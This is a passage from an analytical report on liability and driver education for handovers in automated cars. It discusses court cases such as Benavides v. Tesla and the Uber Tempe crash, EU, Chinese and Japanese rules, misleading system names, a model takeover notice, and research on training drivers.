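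McGee had settled separately with the injured people, as Fortune (2025) reported before the trial. Tesla did not owe his 67% share of the victims' losses, but it did owe punitive damages. These raised its total to nearly twice the value of those losses, although the jury considered Tesla half as blameworthy as McGee.

The punitive damages are also the part of the award most open to attack. Tesla says that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation. If the court counts only the $42.6 million in compensation that Tesla owes, the cap is about $128 million and the punitive award exceeds it. If the court counts the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the award is within it. Tesla wants no punitive damages at all, and cites a 2025 ruling in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow them on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

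Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated that month, lists the appeal as pending.

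Even if Tesla loses, the case will not settle the law on handovers. The federal judges are applying Florida law, which Florida's own courts may read differently. Also, McGee was not allowed to look away, whereas a driver using conditional automation is, so a jury could hardly start by assigning that driver two-thirds of the fault.

### American law in 2026

Congress has not decided who is liable when an automated car crashes, so state law applies. In most states, that means the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that both the manufacturer and the driver may be liable if a conditional system requests a takeover too late or the person fails to respond. It also said that some carmakers had retreated from conditional automation because of this risk. The risk may have contributed, although Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz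 reportedly retreated because of high costs and weak demand.

The main federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would not create new liability rules, and companies that complied with it could still be sued. It would require manufacturers to submit safety cases to the road safety regulator and would override conflicting state bans on manufacture. Representative Robert Latta introduced the bill in February, and a subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11. In May it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

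Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer or operator when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law with its system engaged. The state takes these notices into account when it decides on permits, but they do not provide any compensation.

Under American law, a jury can consider everything that contributed to a crash, including how the company designed the warning. But the process can be slow, and the *Benavides* trial began six years after the crash. The outcome is also hard to predict, so a driver deciding whether to read behind the wheel cannot know what share of the blame a jury would give her if she crashed.

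### Prosecuting the person who should have been watching

A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty and cannot convict them of a percentage of an offence. The defendant has nearly always been the person in the driver's seat.

In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. It had not been designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

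Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last few seconds. Prosecutors said she was watching a television programme on her phone, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been checking work messages. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators weakly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

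A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Also in 2023, a California court gave probation to Kevin Aziz Riad, who had pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. His Tesla had left a motorway on Autopilot, run a red light and killed two people.

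Japanese and Chinese courts have reached similar results. In April 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot accelerated into a group of motorcyclists who had stopped on the Tomei Expressway after an earlier crash, killing one. *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a court convicted the driver of negligent driving. The court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, because nobody could tell whether the system had malfunctioned or merely reached its limits. The dead man's family sued Tesla in California, where a judge sent them back to the Japanese courts.

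The Chinese case is much easier. In September 2025 a man named Wang drove off drunk, turned on assisted driving, bypassed the car's monitoring with an illegal accessory and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car eventually stopped in the road, and passers-by called the police. A court sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court has since made the judgment a guiding case for other courts. According to Legal Daily, its principle is that a person who activates assisted driving is still the one carrying out the driving task.

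That principle works for assisted driving but leaves a gap at higher levels of automation. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, point out that the more driving a system does, the harder it becomes to attribute a crash to the human driver, while the system itself cannot be punished. Several countries, including Germany, do not hold companies criminally liable either, so there may be no one to convict after a death during automated driving. Gless and Ligeti want EU lawmakers to address this instead of leaving it to judges. Many fatal accidents involve no crime, but the gap is troubling when a company knowingly sells a system that requests takeovers too late and no individual engineer or manager did enough to be guilty alone.

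### A mock trial in Japan

After the Tomei crash, a committee of Japan's Society of Automotive Engineers wanted to know how a civil court would treat a driver's natural limitations. In December 2022 it held a mock trial of a fictional case in Meiji University's courtroom, with expert witnesses and a judgment.

The imaginary driver had been using assisted driving for about two hours and felt a little sleepy. His car was following a lorry at 80 km/h, below its set speed of 120 km/h. The lorry suddenly changed lanes, revealing an object on the road. No longer following a vehicle, the car accelerated towards the object. The system issued no takeover request, so the driver had to notice for himself that he needed to take over. He braked, swerved and rolled the car. The crash broke several of his bones and destroyed a vase worth about $130,000. He sued the manufacturer and the dealer for $268,000.

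One human-factors expert testified that people find it hard to stay alert while only monitoring, and that they miss more after about 30 minutes. The unexpected acceleration could also have startled the driver into jerking the wheel. A second expert criticised the explanations the driver had received. The dealer had given him a document to sign without explaining anything aloud, and nobody had told him that the car might speed up in such a situation.

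The court found no design defect, because the car met the safety standards and no rule required it to compensate for a drowsy driver. But it found the manufacturer responsible for a warning defect and the dealer in breach of its duty to explain. It held that expecting drivers to read and understand a manual was not enough. The driver bore 60% of the responsibility, so he received 40% of his claim, or $107,000.

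A mock judgment is not binding, but its 60:40 division is close to the Miami jury's 67:33, even though that jury applied a different country's law and considered a far more reckless driver. The two decisions differ most on design. The mock court treated compliance with standards as practically settling the question, whereas Tesla was held liable despite compliance. The Japanese approach gives manufacturers certainty but makes the standard-setters responsible for noticing problems first.

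### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product. It also makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise after sale through updates under their control, so a company could be liable for an update that shortened the warning before a handover. Cars already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

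A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But once she has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

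The directive then requires courts to presume a defect in several situations. For a handover, these could apply as follows:

- the manufacturer refuses to disclose the relevant records when the court orders it to;
- the car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example by waiting seven seconds for the driver where Regulation 157 requires ten;
- the car obviously malfunctions, for example by switching off at 130 km/h without any request.

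If a claimant has established a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

These presumptions would have mattered in a case like the Tomei crash, where nobody could tell a malfunction from a limitation. An injured motorcyclist in Europe could argue that a car that accelerates into stationary people is unsafe in either case, and that the manufacturer has the data to prove otherwise. It makes sense to put the burden on manufacturers because they can look inside the system and the victim can't, though they may fairly complain that a presumption can make them pay for crashes they did not cause.

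The directive protects bystanders particularly well, since a manufacturer cannot pay them less because somebody else, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. Victims like those in Florida could recover their full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then claim part of it from the driver under national law. They would receive no punitive damages under the directive. An injured driver is less well protected, because a court can reduce her compensation for her own fault. The directive does not set the length of a transition period, so where no other rule does, the court would still have to decide what people are entitled to expect.

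### China: one crash, two causes

China's draft traffic law leaves compensation to the existing rules. In a 2026 opinion on disputes involving AI, the Supreme People's Court explained how those rules apply. The lawyer Tian Yongwei summarised the opinion for Legal Daily.

The ordinary rules for road accidents apply to both assisted and automated cars, and the traffic police assess each party's role in the crash. A victim who sues the manufacturer or seller over a defect does not have to prove negligence. A consumer harmed by misleading advertising can also bring a claim.

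The part of the opinion most useful for handovers concerns crashes with two causes. When a defect in a car with assisted driving combines with the driver's fault, the victim can sue the driver and whoever is liable for the defect together. Tian's example is a driver who lets go of the wheel and falls asleep in a car that fails to sound the alarm. Each defendant pays according to their contribution, and the Civil Code divides the loss equally if a court cannot determine their shares. The result resembles the Florida verdict without the punitive damages, and it has the same weakness for victims, who may have to collect from two defendants.

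That passage mentions only assisted driving. If a conditional system warned a driver late and she also took over late, the court would have to apply the general provisions of the Civil Code and would probably reach the same division.

### Japan: AI that assists and AI that people rely on

In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published guidance on how existing civil law applies to AI, mainly when AI harms a third party. The lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) explain in *METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”* that the ministry distinguishes AI that only assists a person's judgement from AI that people are meant to rely on instead of their own judgement.

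A person who uses AI for assistance must take as much care as they would without it. The developer's main duty is to explain the system's limits and risks, and it is rarely liable to third parties because the user is expected to catch mistakes. AI counts as replacing the user's judgment, rather than assisting it, only if there is a real need to leave the decision to the AI and it is accurate and safe enough, for example at least as good as an ordinary person at the same work. Users of this kind of AI do not have to check every output, but they must set up a sound process around it and keep that process working. The developer has to meet a higher standard than for AI that only assists.

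In one of the ministry's examples, a company inspects handbags with an AI that reads X-ray images and hands the uncertain ones to a human reviewer. The AI very rarely misses anything, but it misses a blade left in one bag, and a consumer cuts herself. The company would probably not be liable just because nobody looked at that image. A court would ask whether the company had chosen sensibly which images to send to a person, whether its reviewers were skilled, and whether it had checked that the AI was not getting worse. The developer would have to show that it had reduced misses as far as possible and explained where people needed to step in.

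Assisted driving clearly falls into the first category. Conditional automation seems to belong in the second until the takeover request, after which the driver must use her own judgement again. Her duty of care would then change within ten seconds, and the guidance does not make clear which duty applies in between. The duty to build a sound process also suits a haulage firm better than a private motorist, who has essentially no process to build. The ministry recognises that some AI, such as software agents, fits both categories. Its guidance only interprets existing law, and the courts will ultimately decide how that law applies.

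### The moral crumple zone

Many of these cases may involve what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology and the company behind it, by absorbing the blame even when they had little control over what happened. Elish drew the idea from older accidents, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. She argued that people blame operators out of proportion to their control, not that operators never make mistakes.

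The Uber case fits her argument. The company chose the software, the late alarm and the use of a single operator, yet only the operator got a criminal record. The Tomei case also fits, because the court convicted the driver and left open whether there was a defect.

*Benavides* fits Elish's argument only in part. The jury put most of the fault on the driver, but it also held Tesla liable for $243 million. The argument is weaker in civil courts because they can divide responsibility and because victims have good reason to pursue the party with the most money. In the mock trial, too, the manufacturer and dealer bore 40% of the responsibility. The argument is stronger in criminal courts, which judge one defendant at a time, because it is much easier to prove that a driver was looking at a phone than that a company's safety culture was reckless.

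An obvious objection to Elish is that these drivers chose to look away. McGee had ignored dozens of warnings, and Vasquez's job rules forbade her to use a phone while driving. Wang bought a device to defeat the monitoring, so it would make no sense to call him a scapegoat. If courts excused such people, other drivers would have less reason to watch the road, and pedestrians would be in more danger.

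Yet a choice can be both predictable and blameworthy. As the expert in the mock trial testified, people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and companies know it. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible too, but not to acquit a driver who picked up her phone. The fairest test is what the person could realistically have done. McGee had 11 seconds of clear road in which a glance would have been enough. The woman who crashed at second 8 had two seconds at the wheel, and she had been looking away because the system allowed it. Blaming her for most of that crash would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

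## Explaining the switching conditions to users

A court can more fairly blame a driver for a late takeover if she knew beforehand what would end automated driving and what she would then have to do. She cannot work this out just by using the car, because the engineers chose the switching conditions and the car may drive well for months before it reaches one she has not encountered.

### What a driver needs to know

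Before she first looks away from the road, somebody has to tell her:

- on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the system works;
- what will make it hand back control;
- what the takeover request looks, sounds and feels like;
- how long she has to respond;
- what she may do in the meantime;
- what the car will do if she does not respond;
- when she becomes responsible for the driving.

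An engineer's description of a switching condition may be useless to a driver. A manufacturer might define heavy rain by the share of lane markings that a camera can still detect, but the driver sees only how fast her wipers are going. Telling her that the system will hand back control "when you need the fast wipers" is less exact, but she can act on it.

Limits that the car cannot detect deserve the most prominence in what users are told, because the car cannot warn of them. UNECE Regulation 171, which covers assisted driving, allows such limits if the manufacturer documents them and satisfies the approval authority that the system is still safe. If a system cannot recognise ice, for example, a driver who has learned only that the car "will warn you when it reaches its limits" will wrongly expect a warning on an icy road.

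Some of the answers depend on the country, because laws differ on whether the driver may hold a phone and how quickly she must take over. The car tracks its position, so it could change the explanation when it crosses a border.

### When to explain

Buyers are willing to learn about a car's assistance features when they collect it. McDonald, Carney and McGehee surveyed 1,212 American owners of recent models for *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018). Only about half of those who had bought from a dealer remembered being offered training on these features, but nearly nine in ten of those offered it accepted. Training at the dealership doesn't reach other people who may drive the car, such as the buyer's husband, a colleague who rents it or a later owner. California's 2018 rules for automated cars addressed part of this problem by asking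 manufacturers how they would educate second-hand buyers.

An explanation at first use reaches all these people if the car can tell them apart. Mercedes-Benz required owners in California to watch a video before they could use Drive Pilot. A car could likewise lock automated driving for each new driver profile until that person has gone through the explanation.

People tend to forget limits they never encounter. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (2013), Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people a correct, an incomplete or a partly false description of a cruise control system that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Each then drove with it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Their understanding moved towards what they had experienced, and they tended to forget limits they had only read about. A driver who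 learns in May that fog limits the system may therefore have forgotten by November, and a reminder at the start of autumn would help her more than a longer explanation in May.

Each time the driver turns the system on, the car can tell her about this journey: "Available for 18 km. Roadworks after that." The message should leave out anything that is the same every day, because otherwise she will soon dismiss it without looking at it.

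While the system is driving, a display can keep the user up to date. A 2026 proposal on the guidance to Regulation 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would make clear that the car must continuously present enough information for the user to take over. It mentions ambient lighting, warning symbols and a change of dashboard colour as ways to do this. Coloured lighting is good for showing whether the car or the user is driving, but it is hard to see how it could show that the left lane is closed ahead.

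A takeover request comes too late for the user to learn anything from it. With ten seconds left to take over, she needs one instruction, and it should use the symbol and sound she has already learned.

The driver may also need an explanation if the handover fails. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the countries and campaigners seeking clearer handover rules in Regulation 185 want the car to promptly tell the user when it has broken off a handover and why. Under their proposal, if the driver had asked for control but was not properly engaged when the time ran out, the car could resume automated driving. Without a clear message, she might wrongly think she was steering.

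A software update can change every switching condition overnight. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to make rules to reduce the chance that people unknowingly use a car in a way that its authorisation no longer allows. It is better to lock the changed function until the next driver has seen what is different than to rely on an email to the registered owner, who may not be the next driver.

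### Manual, video, tutorial or display

A manual can cover every switching condition, and owners can search it, but it is also the easiest form of explanation to ignore. Japan's mock court held that a manufacturer could not rely on drivers to read and understand one. *Life Is Too Short to RTFM* (Blackler et al., 2016) drew on 170 people over seven years and found that most did not read manuals.

A video can play the actual chime and show the symbol, which is hard to do on paper, but a driver can let it run while she adjusts her seat. An interactive tutorial makes her act, for example by pressing the control that ends automated driving, and the car can check whether she got it right. In *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), Forster and colleagues compared an owner's manual, an interactive tutorial and a general description in a simulator with 24 people. People who used the manual or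 the tutorial understood and operated the system better than those given the general description. So people do learn from a manual when an experimenter asks them to read it, and the tutorial's main advantage in ordinary life may be that drivers cannot ignore it as they can a manual.

Displays can inform the driver at the right moment, but only if she knows what the symbols mean. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation interface usability* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz with assisted driving. Half of the viewers first got a short introduction to the symbols. Most viewers without it struggled to tell when the steering assistance had become inactive. Many of those with it could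 tell, but they often could not explain why it had happened, which a driver needs to know to predict the next handover.

The problem is worse in a car that offers both assisted driving and conditional automation. In assisted driving, UNECE requires a visual warning with a sound or vibration once the driver has looked away for five seconds, unless the car can confirm that she has seen the visual part. This warning means "look up", but a similar combination in conditional automation means "take over". Regulation 171 therefore requires the status display for assisted driving to be unmistakably different from that of any automated system in the same car.

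Even well-informed drivers may not apply what they know. In a small simulator study, Boelhouwer and colleagues (*Should I take over?*, 2019) gave some participants detailed information about what a partly automated car could and could not do, but this did not clearly help them decide when to take over.

### What the law requires providers to explain

The most detailed list of information duties covers assisted driving. Besides the manual, UNECE obliges manufacturers under Regulation 171 to provide clear and accessible material free of charge, in words that a non-technical reader can understand. It has to cover, among other things:

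- the driver's responsibilities and the proper use of the system;
- its capabilities, limitations and boundaries;
- how it changes from one mode to another, including to an automated system;
- how to switch it on and off and override it;
- what its messages and signals mean;
- how the car behaves when it reaches a boundary, when it goes beyond one and when something fails.

The car itself must warn the driver in suitable time when it detects an approaching boundary, and its messages must help her understand what the system can do and what her own tasks are. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to the regulation that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers will study and understand the material.

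For conditional automation, the corresponding duty is in Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. It requires clear guidance on how the system works, its limitations and the safety precautions, according to the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring clubs, adds that a car may be technically able to drive while its owner does not know how to operate it safely. GlobalAutoRegs records that in October 2026 the United Kingdom listed "unclear assessment pathways for user information requirements" among the drafting problems in the new rules. Manufacturers will therefore have to explain the system to users, but they may not know what evidence an authority would accept that the explanation is good enough.

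In August 2021, China's industry ministry published guidance that sets out a similar duty for both assisted and automated driving. Manufacturers should clearly tell users what the functions can and cannot do, what the driver must do, what the car's signals mean, and how and under what conditions the functions start and end. The last item amounts to a duty to explain the switching conditions. Japan's guidelines set the same expectation for providers, but only as soft law.

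American federal rules contain no equivalent. In July 2026 NHTSA invited comments, due by 31 July 2027, on topics for new voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include the design of displays and controls, and accessibility for disabled people. Since 2023 California has required a dealer or manufacturer selling a car with an assisted-driving feature to give the buyer a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limitations. They must do so again when an update adds such a feature.

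In Germany, the provider's explanation has a direct legal effect. The Road Traffic Act allows drivers to use an automated function only as intended, and the manufacturer's system description largely defines the intended use, so the wording of the manual can determine whether a driver was allowed to look away. The car must also alert the driver if she uses the function in a way that conflicts with the description.

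### Rules on names and advertising

Advertising can mislead users about a system even when the manual is careful. Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to mislead customers, in documents and educational material, about what a system can do or how automated it is. In the introduction, UNECE adds that manufacturers should not promote a system with terms that national authorities have found misleading.

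Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two criminal offences concerning how vehicles are marketed. Section 78 lets the government reserve certain words and symbols for authorised automated vehicles, and a business that uses them to promote or sell any other vehicle commits an offence. In 2025 the Department for Transport consulted on a list that included "self-driving" and "driverless". Section 79 covers any commercial communication likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whether or not it uses a listed term. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and managers can be liable as well as the company. Both sections are part of a scheme that the government aims to complete in the second half of 2027.

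While a car's authorisation is suspended, the car does not count as authorised for the purposes of these offences. A company that kept calling it "self-driving" in its showrooms could therefore commit an offence, even if the same advertisement was lawful before the suspension.

China tightened its rules after a crash that involved a handover. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was using assisted driving at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province when it approached roadworks. By Xiaomi's account, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier within a few seconds of the warning. Three students died. In April, the industry ministry told car industry representatives to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for assisted driving, and to call it combined driver assistance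 instead. Under China's advertising law, authorities can fine a company three to five times what it spent on a false advertisement.

These rules are meant to make drivers more likely to be watching the road already when the system hands back control, though they would not have given the driver in Anhui any more time.

### California's case against Autopilot

The best-known dispute about a name began in July 2022, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of advertising its cars deceptively. The department objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for products that only assisted the driver, and to a promise on Tesla's website of trips with no action required from the person in the driver's seat. The case concerned Tesla's state licences to make and sell cars, so the DMV did not have to show that anybody had crashed.

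Tesla argued that it had told drivers to stay attentive, that the department had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case violated its right to free speech. Supporters of the name "Autopilot" also point out, correctly, that pilots supervise an aircraft's autopilot, but few car buyers have used one.

In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had broken state law. The judge had recommended suspending both licences for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension of sales. By then Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence because the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla went to court to have the finding overturned.

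The state therefore got the name changed without interrupting Tesla's sales, but this took three and a half years, and Tesla kept using the disputed name in the meantime. For other companies, the lesson is that a warning in the manual may not correct a wrong impression created by the name.

### What people understand

Owners often do not know the limits of the systems they use every day, even systems that are simple compared with one that drives by itself. In the survey by McDonald, Carney and McGehee, about 80% of owners of cars with blind-spot monitoring did not know its limitations, and many wrongly believed it could reliably detect vehicles approaching very fast. Nearly 40% did not know the limitations of forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, or confused the two.

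A system's name affects what people expect of it. For *What's in a name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the IIHS surveyed 2,005 American drivers about assisted driving systems, giving them only the product names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of four rival names. Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

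That survey could not separate the effect of the word from that of Tesla's reputation. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) avoided this problem by using two invented names for the same system. The study introduced the system to 90 people as either "AutonoDrive", with an emphasis on its abilities, or "DriveAssist", with an emphasis on its limits. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made it sound as if the car could drive itself, while only a handful of the DriveAssist group did. The AutonoDrive group also overestimated what the system could do. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the study shows their combined effect, not the effect of the name alone.

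Experience with a system may shape users' expectations more than its name does. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users. Among those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. "Super Cruise" sounds more modest than "Autopilot", but the system lets people take their hands off the wheel, which may have influenced them more than the name. A ban on misleading names is easy to introduce and worth having, but it would not address the effect of hands-free driving, which may be larger.

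Specialists also mix up the levels. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers who advise the industry, gave Regulation 157 as an example of the rules for lower-level driver assistance, although it covers conditional automation. The FIA notes that such confusion can lead some drivers to trust assistance too much and others to distrust it and switch it off, losing its safety benefits.

### Whom the warning protects

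Critics of disclosure suspect that it mainly protects the company. After a crash, the provider can produce the manual, the video and a record of the driver pressing "I understand". Tesla's defence in *Benavides* relied partly on such warnings. A cautious lawyer will also prefer the broadest wording, such as "the system may request a takeover at any time for any reason". That wording is accurate, but drivers can't learn from it whether to expect a request at roadworks.

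*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that lawmakers like disclosure duties because they appear to solve a problem at little cost, but that ordinary people don't read the information and can't use it well. The argument is strongest for long documents about rare and complicated decisions, such as mortgages. A takeover is much easier to explain because it is a short physical action that a driver may repeat every week. Still, the critics are right that a signature proves very little about whether a user understood the explanation. The law can limit reliance on signed disclosures by requiring providers to show that typical users understood the explanation, and by refusing to accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design that the provider could reasonably have built.

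The opposite danger is that a provider trying to be thorough will write something that nobody reads. For *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened the terms of service spent about a minute on a text that should have taken at least 15, and 98% overlooked a clause that required them to hand over their first-born child. Unlike the students, who had nothing at stake in those terms, a driver has her life at stake, but she may still skip a long explanation because she wants to drive her new car.

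Regulation 171's list has 16 items if each part is counted separately. At 100 words per item, the explanation would run to 1,600 words and take nearly seven minutes to read. A driver could reasonably read that at home, but not on a slip road. A short notice should therefore cover the few things that could kill the driver, and a fuller guide should cover the rest. The Study Group on Consumers' Response to Digitalization took this approach in its own advice on AI, with a handbook for people who wanted detail and a pamphlet for those who knew little. Its panel also cautioned against dwelling on risk alone, because frightened consumers may give up a product that would have helped them.

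### A model notice

The following notice is for Motorway Mode, a fictional conditional automation system. The car would show the notice at first use and after any relevant update, and read it aloud on request.

> Motorway Mode drives the car on motorways at up to 110 km/h in dry weather. While the steering-wheel light is blue, you may read or watch the car's screen, but stay awake, sober and in your seat. You will have to take over before your exit, at roadworks, in rain or fog, or after a fault. The car will signal this with a chime, a red hands symbol and a shaking seat. You then normally have ten seconds to look at the road and hold the wheel. When the light turns white, you are driving. If you do nothing, the car will stop, possibly in a traffic lane, and you may face prosecution. If the car behaves oddly, take over without waiting for the signal.

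The table matches each sentence to the duties in Regulation 185, as the FIA describes them, and in the Chinese guidance. The last column gives the closest item in Regulation 171, which would not bind this system but is the most specific standard available.

| Sentence | Regulation 185 | China's 2021 guidance | Closest item in Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Motorway Mode drives ..." | Limitations | Functions and their limits | System boundaries |
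| "While the steering-wheel light is blue ..." | Safety precautions | Driver's duties | Driver's responsibilities and proper use |
| "You will have to take over ..." | Limitations | Conditions for ending the function | Behaviour at boundaries; failures |
| "The signal is ..." | Operation | Meaning of signals | Messages and their interpretation |
| "You then normally have ..." | Operation | How the function ends | Transition between modes |
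| "When the light turns white ..." | Operation | Meaning of signals | Status indication |
| "If you do nothing ..." | Safety precautions | Driver's duties | Behaviour beyond boundaries |
| "If the car behaves oddly ..." | Safety precautions | Driver's duties | Driver's responsibilities |

None of these duties expressly requires the words about prosecution. Those words are included because a driver who expects the car to stop safely may otherwise think she can ignore the request without consequences. The provider would have to adapt them, and the permission to read, for each country. The word "normally" allows for severe failures, and the last sentence matters most under Germany's rule on obvious signs of trouble.

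The notice leaves out how to switch the system on, what data it records and who pays for damage. These belong in the longer guide, since a driver can take over safely without knowing them.

Before using the notice, the provider should test it on people like its customers, including older drivers and those who read the language poorly. It could show them the text once, wait a day and ask what they would do if the seat shook. Even if all 50 people tested answered correctly, the true share of drivers who misunderstood could still be as high as about 6%. The provider would need roughly 300 correct answers in a row to be reasonably confident that the share was below 1%.

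## Teaching users to take over and checking that they can

A driver could answer every question about the Motorway Mode notice correctly and still steer into a car in her blind spot the first time she takes over. The notice gives her facts, but taking over is also a skill, and people learn skills mostly through practice.

### The skills a takeover needs

A driver who takes over well can do five things:

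- tell whether she or the car is driving;
- stay able to respond while the car drives;
- look around in a fixed order before she acts;
- choose sensibly between braking and steering;
- leave the controls alone while the car is still coping.

Even professionals have to work at keeping track of who is in control. For *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight assessors from the Dutch driving test authority behind a dummy steering wheel in the back of a car, while a hidden driver took them through real traffic jams. One assessor pressed the takeover buttons too soon, while the display was still changing, and thought the system had not reacted. Another kept quickly checking whether he or the system was driving.

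A driver's ability to take back control depends partly on what she chooses to do while the car drives itself. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make a simulated commute with conditional automation on five consecutive days. More than 80% used their phones. Others read or opened laptops, some rearranged the cabin or changed their seating position, and a few slept. A driver using a laptop needs longer to take over than one using a phone, which she can drop in a second, because she has to find somewhere to put the laptop before she can steer.

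The fixed order matters because a startled driver tends to grab the wheel before looking. If she has no time to check the mirrors, braking in her own lane is usually safer than swerving, since she does not know what is beside her. Most of the drivers who avoided a collision in the French simulator experiment had braked. Steering may be better when a lorry is close behind and the next lane is empty, but only if she has looked.

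The hardest skill to teach is judging when to leave the controls alone. If the car is already braking for a fallen load, a driver who takes over may not have seen what the car has detected. *Do you trust me?* describes an experiment in which a car that seemed to drive itself swerved around a suddenly revealed hazard. After a couple of hours' experience on public roads, most participants did not intervene. That was right if the car was coping, but it would be dangerous if the car was not. A workable rule for drivers is to get ready, look, and let the car finish an emergency manoeuvre unless it is plainly heading for a collision.

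### Reading, watching and practising

A short text can teach drivers more than a manual. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (2025), Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used assisted driving. Each received extracts from owners' manuals, a short illustrated guide, or simulator practice with problems such as fog, faded lane markings and an undetected motorcycle. The guide improved understanding of the systems' limits most. On the road, its readers also switched on the steering assistance 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Using automation more does not necessarily make someone better at taking over from it, though the researchers treat the increase as a sign of safer use.

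Better understanding may not lead to better decisions. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments on assisted driving with 60 people each. All the training improved people's knowledge. Questions with feedback helped most in the first experiment, and training in a real car beat video in the second. Participants then drove a simulator into situations that the driver-assistance systems could not handle, and no type of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the systems off. This result shows that a good score on a knowledge test is weak evidence of good driving, but it does not show that training is useless, because every participant had received some.

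Simulators let people practise emergencies without danger, but few car dealers have room for one. Virtual-reality headsets take up less space, and Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) tested them against a user manual and a fixed simulator. They cited evidence that people change lanes about as well with headsets as with stereoscopic screens, and show similar bodily responses. A headset can't reproduce the force of hard braking, but it can make drivers look over their shoulders.

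Supervised practice on the road has the opposite strengths. The driver feels her own car's wheel and pedals, and she can rehearse planned takeovers before motorway exits with an instructor. But the instructor can't safely stage an emergency, such as a load falling onto the road ahead, so she would have to practise for emergencies elsewhere.

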